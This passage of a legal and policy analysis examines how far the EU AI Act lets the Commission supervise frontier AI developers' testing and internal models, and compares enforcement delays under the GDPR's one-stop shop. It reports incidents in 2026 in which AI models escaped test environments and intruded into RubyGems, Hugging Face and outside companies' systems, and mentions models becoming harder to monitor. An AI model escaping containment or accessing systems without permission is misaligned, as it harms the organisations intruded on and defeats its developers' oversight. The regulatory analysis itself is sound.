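The Commission doesn't have to take these enforcement steps in order. It can fine a provider for breaking Article 55 without having tested the model, but it can order risk mitigation only after an evaluation. It can also act on a warning from its panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model if a simple majority agrees, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

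Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a plan to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

### August to December 2026

The AI Office already had incidents to ask about when its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In May, OpenAI models had left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes shared code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

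The first requests for information went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported two days later. Commissioner Virkkunen later described the questions to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that they covered three subjects:

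- security, including whether a model runs in an environment that it cannot break out of
- evaluation of the model by outsiders
- monitoring of how the model is used

Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says the requests to the group of more than 30 covered copyright as well as security. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission also approached providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

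Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. By then the Commission had said that the Act required OpenAI to report the May incident and that OpenAI never did. This matters for the legal dispute because the Act could only have required a report if it applied to an accident in testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the office judged these documents insufficient and had turned to formal requests by mid-October. In November it wanted more detail on the incidents and on what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to an article that Uuk summarises.

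On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission's powers had begun four months earlier, and requesting information was the only one it had publicly confirmed using.

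In a formal case, OpenAI could argue that a fine for its incidents in May and July would be retroactive. The Act's duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The Commission would have an easier time with a failure that continued past that date, such as a report that was still missing or a weakness in risk assessment that the company had not fixed.

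### Two readings of the Act

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He said that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions" and that experts had not reached a clear consensus.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by Zhang Ying, argues for the product-law reading from the definitions in Article 3. Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Together, these definitions mean that a company testing a model it has never supplied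 to anyone is not yet a provider with duties under the Act for that model.

Other parts of the text support this reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, provides that the duties for general-purpose models should apply "once" the models are on the market.

The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. At a frontier developer, it usually ends months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

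The text gives the Commission a good deal of support, because three of its provisions would make little sense if a developer had no duties before release. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market, and for safety measures throughout its lifecycle. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, and the provider may learn this before training is finished.

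The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take the same position, as does the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that under the Code, signatories should assess risks during development and continue developing a model only if they find those risks acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow it.

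Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model at all from the question of what a developer must do before releasing a model that it does cover. The passages about lifecycle and development are strong evidence that a developer has duties before release. They are much weaker evidence that the Act covers a model its developer never supplies to anyone, because Article 2 sets the Act's scope, and the only activity it mentions for models is placing them on the market.

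EU car safety rules work similarly. A Detroit manufacturer that wants to sell a car in Europe has to design and test it to European standards at home, but those rules don't apply to a prototype that never leaves its American test track.

### A model on sale in the EU

The question is easiest to answer for a frontier model that European customers can use. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies wherever the provider is based, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 concern work that a foreign provider does mostly at home. The AI Office can ask a Californian company how it tested a model before release, who outside the company examined it and whether the test environment was secure, and the company can't object that the testing took place in California.

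This lets the Commission use the summer's incidents without treating a test as a product. Stanciuc writes that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Suppose a model now on sale in Europe had escaped from a test in San Francisco two months before its release. The Commission could ask whether the developer had assessed the risk of an escape and what it changed before selling the model. Evidence from inside the company would be important. Huxiu reports that, according to an outside inquiry, OpenAI's team had noticed unusual behaviour in testing in May and let training continue.

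The EU AI Act requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under Recital 106 this holds wherever the training took place. But the Act does not settle what copyright law demands. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that it is still an open question whether EU copyright law itself covers machine learning done outside the EU. A developer could therefore train its model abroad, adopt a policy of obeying EU copyright law, and argue that the law did not apply to its training run.

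The Act's reach is less certain when a developer sells a model only outside the EU, but a customer in, say, Canada builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. The Future of Life Institute thinks the model's developer could well have duties under the Act, because Recital 97 extends those duties to models that form part of an AI system, but adds that this reading still needs confirmation in practice.

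Even where a law applies, it may not provide a useful remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators specify other measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem.

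### An unreleased model that harms a European system

Suppose an American developer is testing a model it has not supplied to anyone, and the model escapes and damages a Belgian hospital's network. This is close to a textbook example of the effects doctrine, and the EU would have good grounds in international law to regulate the testing. Whether the AI Act does regulate it depends on the model's relationship to the European market.

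If the developer later releases that model in the EU, the Commission can argue that the developer's duties covered the model's whole lifecycle, including the test. A court might still hesitate to punish the company, because on the day of the accident the duty depended on a release that had not happened. The company could have cancelled the release and owed nothing for that model. The Commission's best reply is that a developer planning to sell a model knows which duties come with it, and that those duties would be nearly useless if they could not cover testing.

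The developer might instead keep the model in-house but sell another version of it. Under the Commission's guidelines, versions made from the same large pre-training run generally belong to one model, so an experimental version that never leaves the company can share its lifecycle with a product used in Europe. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. If that model came from the same pre-training run as one on sale in the EU, the Commission's claim to cover it would be much stronger.

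The hardest case is a model that the developer never meant to release and that has no related model on the market. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to collect data, which is a poor description of an accidental escape.

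As written, the AI Act probably doesn't cover this version of the case. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers of AI systems if the system's output is used in the Union, and one could call an attack on the Belgian hospital an output. But Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used" there, and nobody intended this. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would apply the Act's rules for AI systems, which differ from the duties in Article 55.

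The reporting duty has a further gap because it covers only serious incidents, which Article 55 requires a provider to report "without undue delay". The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). An intrusion that the victim stops after an hour may do none of these things, even if it shows that the developer cannot contain its model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable but that future ones might not be. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting, with a template stating that filing a report is not an admission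 of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The strongest penalties also suit this case poorly. A recall has no effect if nobody in Europe has the model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, spoke to Soares about restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Fines and demands for better containment would still make sense if the Act applied.

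Other laws might fill part of the gap. Huxiu points out that a person who did what these models did would have committed a series of crimes, but criminal hacking laws generally require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if a company lost control of a test. Gori said that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI developer should only have to say that it didn't want the accident to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one.

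### A model used only inside an American laboratory

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and may never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies also use their models to help build the next ones. A failure in that work may involve a model more capable than any a regulator has seen.

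Pistillo argues that the Act can cover such models, and the argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network itself, and a system is the model plus the software that lets people use it and lets it act. The steps are these:

1. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service in the EU, and under Article 3(11) this includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union".
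2. A developer that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent has therefore arguably put a system into service in the EU.
3. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
4. The developer then has the duties in Articles 53 and 55 for that model, although no customer has ever used it.

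The argument is careful and fits the wording well. It also fits practice, since staff have little use for an internal model until someone has built it into a system. However, it depends on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot extend the law beyond what the article allows. Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that "placing on the market" directly includes a company's use of its own model in its business. He finds this less persuasive because it would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

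The argument also depends on staff in Europe using the model. If engineers in a developer's Dublin office use an internal model, the Commission can point to a connection to the EU. A company could remove that connection by limiting the model to its American offices. In Pistillo's view, the Act could still apply if American staff send the system's results to European colleagues who use them, since Article 2(1)(c) covers output used in the Union. A company determined to stay outside the Act could stop that too, though doing so would somewhat hinder its European research.

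Under Recital 97, the duties don't apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This would probably exclude a model that sorts a company's invoices, but not one that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, because the company would struggle to argue that such work is inessential. A model that helps researchers develop the chatbot's successor falls somewhere between the two. The Commission's guidelines include use in internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market, which suggests that the Commission is willing to treat some models used internally as covered.

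Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and her co-authors warn that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could organise ordinary product work as research to avoid the Act. They compare this with Japan's use of a scientific exemption in international whaling rules, under which it killed about 330 whales a year. The words "sole purpose" should limit the tactic, because a model that also fixes bugs in the developer's products and answers its lawyers' questions is not used only for research. A model that only runs experiments on how to train better models is harder to classify, and it could be among a company's most dangerous.

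California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, a duty the EU's AI Act does not state explicitly. According to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin with deployment, and the laws supervise activity inside laboratories only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and, in Illinois, yearly outside audits. SB 53 is therefore clearer than the AI Act about a model used only by staff in San Francisco, though it is less demanding in other respects.

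### What would settle the matter

The Commission's guidelines explain how it intends to apply the Act, but they don't bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. A case would most likely reach it through a challenge to a fine. If the Commission fined OpenAI for failing to control risks in testing, the company could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A case could reach the Court of Justice sooner if a European victim sued a developer in a national court and the judge asked the Court of Justice what the Act means.

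A court could settle most of the dispute by ruling on whether Article 55's duty to address risks from development applies to a model that its developer has not placed on the EU market. If it does, the EU can supervise testing at any developer whose models reach the threshold, perhaps including one with no European customers, and the US government would object strongly. If it does not, the court would also have to decide which versions of a model count as the same one, and whether use by a developer's European staff counts as placing it on the market. Those decisions would matter a great deal to a company that sells one version in Europe and tests ten others in California.

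The first cases may not produce such a ruling. The Commission could fine a company for an incomplete answer to a request for information, which would raise a much narrower issue. Under Article 93, it can also close a case by accepting a provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk and making them binding. Both sides might prefer that to years in court, and it could improve safety sooner, but the next developer whose test model escaped could make the same legal argument. Parliament and the member states could prevent this by amending Article 2 to cover internal use, or any model that causes serious harm in the EU.

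## Does giving one authority the lead slow enforcement?

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the lead authority in one country runs a case for the whole EU. People who want tougher enforcement often blame this arrangement for delay, but it can't explain all of the delay in their best-known example. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook to Ireland's data protection regulator in June 2013, and the regulator fined the company €1.2 billion in May 2023. Courts had the case for nearly seven of those ten years, and the one-stop shop didn't exist until almost five years after the complaint.

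### How a cross-border case works

Suppose a woman in Vienna thinks that a company with its main European office in Dublin is misusing her data. Her case can go through eight steps:

1. She complains to the Austrian regulator, in German.
2. The Austrian regulator works out which authority has the lead and sends the complaint to Dublin.
3. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, investigates. It asks the company for documents and hears its side.
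4. The Irish regulator writes a draft decision and sends it to every other regulator whose residents the case affects. For a large online service, that means all of them.
5. Those regulators have four weeks to object.
6. If the Irish regulator won't accept an objection, it refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national regulators sit. The Board normally has one or two months to decide, and its decision binds them.
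7. The Irish regulator issues a final decision within a month, following the Board's.
8. The company can challenge the Irish decision in the Irish courts and the Board's decision in the EU courts.

The GDPR sets deadlines for the objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision, but not for the investigation, so a slow lead authority can hold up everyone else. Regulators also lose time because each follows its own country's procedural law, which may give companies and complainants different rights at different stages. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, partly blames these differences for investigations that have often taken years.

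### Where ten years went

Schrems complained shortly after Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency. He argued that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was breaking the law by sending Europeans' data to its American parent. Facebook relied on Safe Harbour, a scheme under which American companies certified that they followed privacy principles. The European Commission had approved the scheme in 2000, and the Irish commissioner thought this approval bound him, so he declined to investigate.

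The dates below come from the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2023), the final decision in the case.

| Period | What happened | Months (rounded) | Who had the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Jun to 21 Oct 2013 | Schrems complains; the commissioner declines to investigate | 4 | Irish regulator |
| 21 Oct 2013 to 20 Oct 2015 | Schrems sues; the EU's Court of Justice strikes down Safe Harbour; the Irish High Court sends the complaint back | 24 | Courts |
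| 20 Oct 2015 to 31 May 2016 | The regulator investigates and writes a first draft | 7 | Irish regulator |
| 31 May 2016 to 16 Jul 2020 | The regulator asks the courts about Facebook's new legal basis; the Court of Justice rules | 50 | Courts |
| 16 Jul to 14 Sep 2020 | The regulator opens a new inquiry and sends Facebook its preliminary view | 2 | Irish regulator |
| 14 Sep 2020 to 20 May 2021 | The High Court freezes the inquiry while it hears Facebook's challenge | 8 | Courts |
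| 20 May 2021 to 6 Jul 2022 | Facebook, Schrems and the US government comment; the regulator revises its draft | 14 | Irish regulator |
| 6 Jul 2022 to 12 May 2023 | Other regulators object; the Board decides; Ireland issues the final decision | 10 | European regulators together |

The case spent about 82 months in the courts, 27 with the Irish regulator and 10 with the European regulators together. Of the 82 months in court, 50 went to a lawsuit started by the Irish regulator, 24 to one by Schrems and only 8 to one by Facebook. Facebook also appealed to Ireland's Supreme Court in 2018 and lost, but the High Court had refused to pause the reference to the Court of Justice during the appeal.

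The regulator could have avoided some of this delay. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that the commissioner should have investigated, so the 24 months were largely due to his refusal. The 50 months are harder to blame on anyone. By then, Facebook relied on standard contractual clauses, a set of contract terms that the European Commission had also approved. The regulator said in its draft that these terms couldn't make up for the lack of legal remedies in the United States, because a contract between two companies doesn't bind the American authorities. But only the Court of Justice can strike down an act of the EU, such as that approval, and a regulator in Paris or Brussels would have faced the same rule. The Irish High Court then sat for 21 days on the main hearing alone and heard five experts on American law.

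The law also kept changing while the case went on. Schrems rewrote his complaint in 2015, after Safe Harbour fell. The GDPR replaced the previous data protection law in 2018, and he later agreed to limit his complaint to events after that date. New standard clauses replaced the old ones in 2021. In October 2022, President Biden signed an order adding safeguards to American surveillance, and the company, by then renamed Meta, asked the regulator to consider revising its draft. Each change added work, and fewer changes would have occurred during a shorter case.

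The one-stop shop's own procedure took up the last ten months. Regulators in Austria, France, Germany and Spain objected to the Irish draft. The formal deadlines for objections, a Board decision and a final decision add up to about four months. The rest of the time went to steps with no deadline, such as Ireland's reply to the objections, which took until late September, and Meta's chance to comment before the dispute went to the Board. After the Board decided, Ireland issued its final decision one day before the deadline.

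Those months had a large effect on the result. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) required Ireland to add a fine and an order about data already in the United States. Under a quicker procedure with no right to object, Ireland would have ordered Meta to suspend the transfers but would not have fined it.

A newer case suggests that investigations can still take years under the GDPR. According to Carolan, in *Meta loses High Court challenge over potential €430 million data privacy fine*, a 2018 complaint against Meta led to a draft decision in October 2025. Meta sued over the draft and lost.

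### Who can appeal, and against whom

The division of work between a lead authority and the Board has also slowed appeals. Ireland began investigating WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in 2021, as The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) recounts. The Board had intervened and the penalty had gone up, so WhatsApp sued the Board. The EU's General Court refused to hear the case because the Board had addressed its decision to the Irish regulator, not the company.

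In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) disagreed, holding that the Board's decision directly concerned WhatsApp. It sent the case back to the General Court, which had not yet considered whether the decision was right. More than seven years after the investigation began, the EU courts had settled only that WhatsApp was allowed to sue. That question would not have arisen if a single authority had investigated and fined the company.

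The same ruling allowed Meta's appeal against its €1.2 billion fine to proceed, according to Newman's *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (2026). The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists that appeal among seven pending challenges that Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok have brought against Board decisions, the oldest of them from 2022. The Irish regulator also brought three cases against the Board in 2023 over the limits of the Board's powers, and the General Court decided them in January 2025.

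Fines usually go unpaid while companies challenge them. Business Recorder reports that Ireland had collected only €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed on large technology companies since 2020, because companies had challenged all but two of its completed investigations.

### What the statistics count

The most widely quoted figure on delay is more than five years old. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC’s Failure* (2021) reported that, by the end of 2020, Ireland had issued final decisions in 4 of the 196 cross-border cases it led, or 2%. The numbers came from a letter by Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner. At about the same time, the Irish regulator told its government that it had concluded 80% of the cases it had received under the GDPR.

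Both figures could be right. The 80% covers every case, including purely Irish ones, and counts any kind of ending. The 2% covers only cases in which Ireland led for the whole EU, and counts only formal final decisions. The 2% therefore understates progress, because cases that arrived in December 2020 and complaints that the company and the complainant had settled both count as failures. The 80% can overstate progress, because a regulator could reach it by answering many simple complaints while a case against Google made no progress.

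Johnny Ryan, the campaigner who wrote the Council's submission, had a stake in the matter. He had complained to the Irish regulator about the online auctions that sell advertising space, and reported that it took eleven months to open a limited inquiry. The submission also quotes the European Court as describing "persistent administrative inertia" in Ireland, but its footnote shows that the phrase comes from an Advocate General, who advises the court. Other regulators shared Ryan's frustration, however. The head of Hamburg's authority said of cases sent to Dublin, "We're here just standing and waiting", and admitted that regulators could be reluctant to investigate smaller national companies before Ireland had dealt with the dominant ones. Delays in Ireland could therefore hold up cases in other countries that did not involve Ireland.

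Ireland's output has since grown. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 208 cross-border complaints concluded in 2025, up from 145 the year before. Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that 163 of these ended in an amicable resolution and only six in a decision. Counting only decisions would therefore still give a very low figure, about 3% of the complaints concluded.

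The Irish regulator's backlog is also growing. In 2025, it received 3,385 new matters in its formal complaint process, domestic and cross-border combined, and concluded 2,569, so it had about 800 more open at the end of the year than at the start. About two thirds of the matters it concluded had arrived before 2025. The regulator, which had 295 staff, acknowledged that the volume had affected how long cases take.

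EU regulators registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and issued 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop, according to the EDPB. One case can produce several procedures, so the higher number of decisions doesn't show that the backlog shrank. The EDPB didn't have to settle any disputes that year, which it attributes to growing consensus. Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok supports that explanation, because a penalty of that size went through without a dispute.

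All these totals consist mainly of small matters. The most common GDPR complaint to the Irish regulator is about a person's request for a copy of their own data, which is very different from an investigation of how a frontier developer tests its models. The large inquiries are a better comparison, but there are few of them.

### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and Council, *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It keeps the one-stop shop but sets time limits, including for the investigation. It applies to complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027, so cases already under way will continue under the old rules.

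| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator that receives the complaint sends it to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Presumed lead authority confirms that it has the lead, or the Board settles who does | 6 weeks to confirm or refer |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| Other regulators comment on the summary | 4 weeks, or 6 in complex cases |
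| Lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, extendable once by up to 12 |
| The same, for a simple case | 12 months after confirming |

If someone complains on 5 April 2027 and every regulator uses all the time it has, the draft decision will be due at the end of September 2028, or September 2029 with the extension. If the other regulators object to the later draft and the dispute takes as long as the one over Meta's data transfers, the final decision will come in the summer of 2030, not counting any appeal.

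The summary of key issues may help more than the deadlines do. It sets out the facts, the proposed scope of the investigation and, where possible, the likely remedies. The other regulators can comment on it early. In Meta's case, they formally objected only after the Irish regulator had spent almost two years on the inquiry.

The regulation also creates a shorter route for complaints about a person's own rights, such as a company's failure to delete data on request. If a regulator has evidence that the company has put the problem right, it can propose to close the complaint, and the complainant has four weeks to object. Ireland already settles many complaints amicably, but Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* explains that the new route doesn't require the two sides to agree. The lead authority can still investigate the company for the same conduct, which matters if the complaint was one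 of thousands.

A missed deadline has fairly mild consequences. A late step remains valid, so a company can't escape a fine because the regulator took 16 months. But Arthur Cox (2025), another Irish law firm, notes that a court can take the delay into account if a complainant sues the regulator for failing to handle a complaint. Also, if the lead authority extends its deadline, other regulators can tell it that people's rights need protection now. If it then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the matter is urgent, and the other regulators can take temporary measures in their own countries.

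The regulation would have done little for Schrems. Ireland opened its new inquiry in August 2020 and circulated a draft 22 months later, within the 27 months the new rules allow for an exceptional case. The High Court froze the inquiry for 8 of those months, and the remaining 14 would have met the ordinary limit too. Recital 31, the regulation's only passage aimed at that kind of freeze, says it is "preferable" that a company normally wait for the final decision before it challenges a step in the procedure. But it leaves national procedural law in place, so an Irish judge could still hear a suit like the one Meta brought in 2020.

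EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text of the regulation could entrench old problems and create new ones. Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, broadly supported the new rules but told the IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, that there was a "question mark" over the time limits. About 45% of his staff already worked on complaints, and he worried that deadlines would draw others away from investigations that the regulator starts itself. If he is right, the regulation could speed up individual complaints, such as disputes over deleted photographs, but delay the cases against large companies that critics most wanted to speed up.

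### Would a central authority be faster?

Cases against large technology companies may be slow whoever runs them, because the companies have money for lawyers, the facts are complicated, and a regulator has to hear the company's defence. A fair test of whether having a lead authority slows enforcement would need to compare those cases with ones that a single authority ran alone from start to finish.

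The European Commission runs such cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened one against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later, in December 2025. WhatsApp's case under the one-stop shop took between two and three years from the start of the investigation to the fine, including the Board's intervention, so central enforcement was at most a year faster. The comparison is weak evidence because the two cases concerned different duties, but it doesn't suggest that having a lead authority makes it take several times longer to impose a fine.

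The AI Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission alone, so there are no transfers of complaints, objections or disputes before the Board. A developer that the Commission fines also knows whom to sue, so the argument that held up WhatsApp's case for five years can't arise. An appeal would still go to the General Court, which takes years to decide a complicated case regardless of how many regulators made the decision.

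Central enforcement shares a serious weakness with the lead-authority system, since both depend on a single body's willingness to act. In 2013 the Irish commissioner declined to investigate and no other regulator could take over the complaint, so Schrems had to spend two years in court to get an investigation started. If the AI Office decided not to pursue a developer, France or Germany could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models instead. A central authority also has to do the same groundwork as a national one, which takes time. The Commission had no other regulators to consult about OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was still assessing the companies' answers in December.

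The GDPR at least lets another regulator bypass a passive lead authority in an urgent case, by imposing measures in its own country for up to three months. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reports that Italy bypassed Ireland in 2021 to ban TikTok's processing of data. The Board can also overrule the lead authority, but only after the lead authority has issued a draft decision that other regulators can dispute.

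Neither safeguard exists outside the EU. If Korea and Australia agreed to let American authorities take the lead on OpenAI, no board could overrule the Americans and no shared court could order them to investigate. A host state that relied on the Americans would therefore need to keep its own power to act, as other countries' aviation regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What delay costs when models improve quickly

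In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) during a legal case lasting n months.

| Length of delay | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Objections and Board decision on Meta's transfers | 2.8 | About 7-fold |
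| 15 months | New limit for a draft decision | 4.2 | About 18-fold |
| 24 months | X case, from opening to fine | 6.7 | About 100-fold |

Suppose that when a regulator opens a case, the best model can complete tasks that take a person one hour. If the trend holds, the best model will be able to complete 18-hour tasks 15 months later, and tasks of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, after 24 months.

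A model that can complete tasks 18 times as long is not 18 times as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model can get better at them without being any more likely to deceive its users or break out of a test. The tasks also don't measure how well a developer's safeguards work, and those may improve too. Some dangerous help, such as a missing step in making a pathogen, might take a model only a minute. A success rate of one half also means the model fails half the time. The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same speed for two years, which nobody can guarantee.

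Facebook was still sending Europeans' data to the United States when the Irish regulator ordered it to stop, so the order was useful even after ten years. Evidence about a particular AI model can go out of date more quickly. A regulator that spends two years proving that a model is unsafe may find that the developer has already replaced it with a far more capable one, which the regulator would then have to test. A decision about how the developer contains its models during testing would stay useful for longer, because the developer may use the same practice for later models.

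## Do cases pile up where companies choose to settle?

Ireland has about 1% of the EU's population, but its data protection regulator leads the EU's cases against Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok. Those companies put their European headquarters in Ireland, and under the GDPR the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads cases against it. Critics have long called the resulting enforcement weak. They disagree about whether the Irish regulator had too few staff or was reluctant to offend companies that matter to Ireland's economy, and about how far the law stopped other regulators from stepping in.

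### How a company's address selects its regulator

The lead regulator is the one in the country of a company's "main establishment", which is normally its central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office counts instead. In February 2024 the EDPB said that a European headquarters qualifies only if it makes these decisions, and that the company must prove this. A company can therefore choose its lead regulator by where it puts the managers who make these decisions, but not by opening an office that exists only on paper.

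OpenAI's move to Dublin changed who could act against it. In March 2023 the company had no establishment in the EU, and Italy's regulator, acting alone, ordered it to stop using Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In February 2024 it made its Dublin subsidiary responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator became its lead authority. When the Italian regulator finished its investigation that December, it sent the file to the Irish regulator to deal with any ongoing breach.

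American companies like Ireland for its low corporation tax and English-speaking workforce. *Dealing with Data Protection Authority Inertia* (Rauhofer, 2021) notes that many digital rights activists believe light privacy enforcement also helped. But Google and Facebook had both settled in Dublin by 2009, nine years before the one-stop shop began. They can't have gone there to secure a lead authority under that rule, though it may have given them a reason to stay.

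### How concentrated the cases are

*Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021) used freedom of information requests to count the complaints that regulators had referred to a lead authority in another country between May 2018 and May 2021. Ireland received 393, or 21%. Ireland, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, France, Sweden and Luxembourg together received 72%. Some of this concentration would occur under any system, because Germany, France and Spain have large economies. But Ireland's share of the complaints was about twenty times its share of the EU's population.

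The concentration is greater among large technology companies. Ireland was the lead authority for 15 of the 33 that Ryan and Toner listed, and the Netherlands came next with six. *5 years* (Ryan, 2023) found that 87% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland concerned just eight companies, including Meta, Google, Airbnb and Tinder.

Fines give a more recent measure. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* reports that Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines by early 2026, and that its total was almost four times that of France, which came second. In the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, which lists every penalty up to April 2026, large technology companies account for more than 99% of the €4.04 billion total, and Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp for about 70%. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403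 million over its use of location data, after an inquiry that began in February 2020. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the new total at about €4.5 billion. These figures exaggerate Ireland's share of the work, since a regulator can fine a very large company far more than a small one for a similar breach.

### Too few staff

The Irish regulator was short of money for two decades before the GDPR, and its budget was still only €19.1 million in 2021. Meta reported general and administrative costs of $9.8 billion that year. Those costs cover much more than lawyers, but Meta could afford to contest every step of a case. Regulators across the EU also lacked people who could examine a company's systems. Ryan and Toner found that only 9.7% of the regulators' staff were technology specialists.

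New cases of all kinds rose by 45% in 2025, to 16,160, while the number concluded rose by only 12%, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the regulator has asked for another €10 million a year to hire staff.

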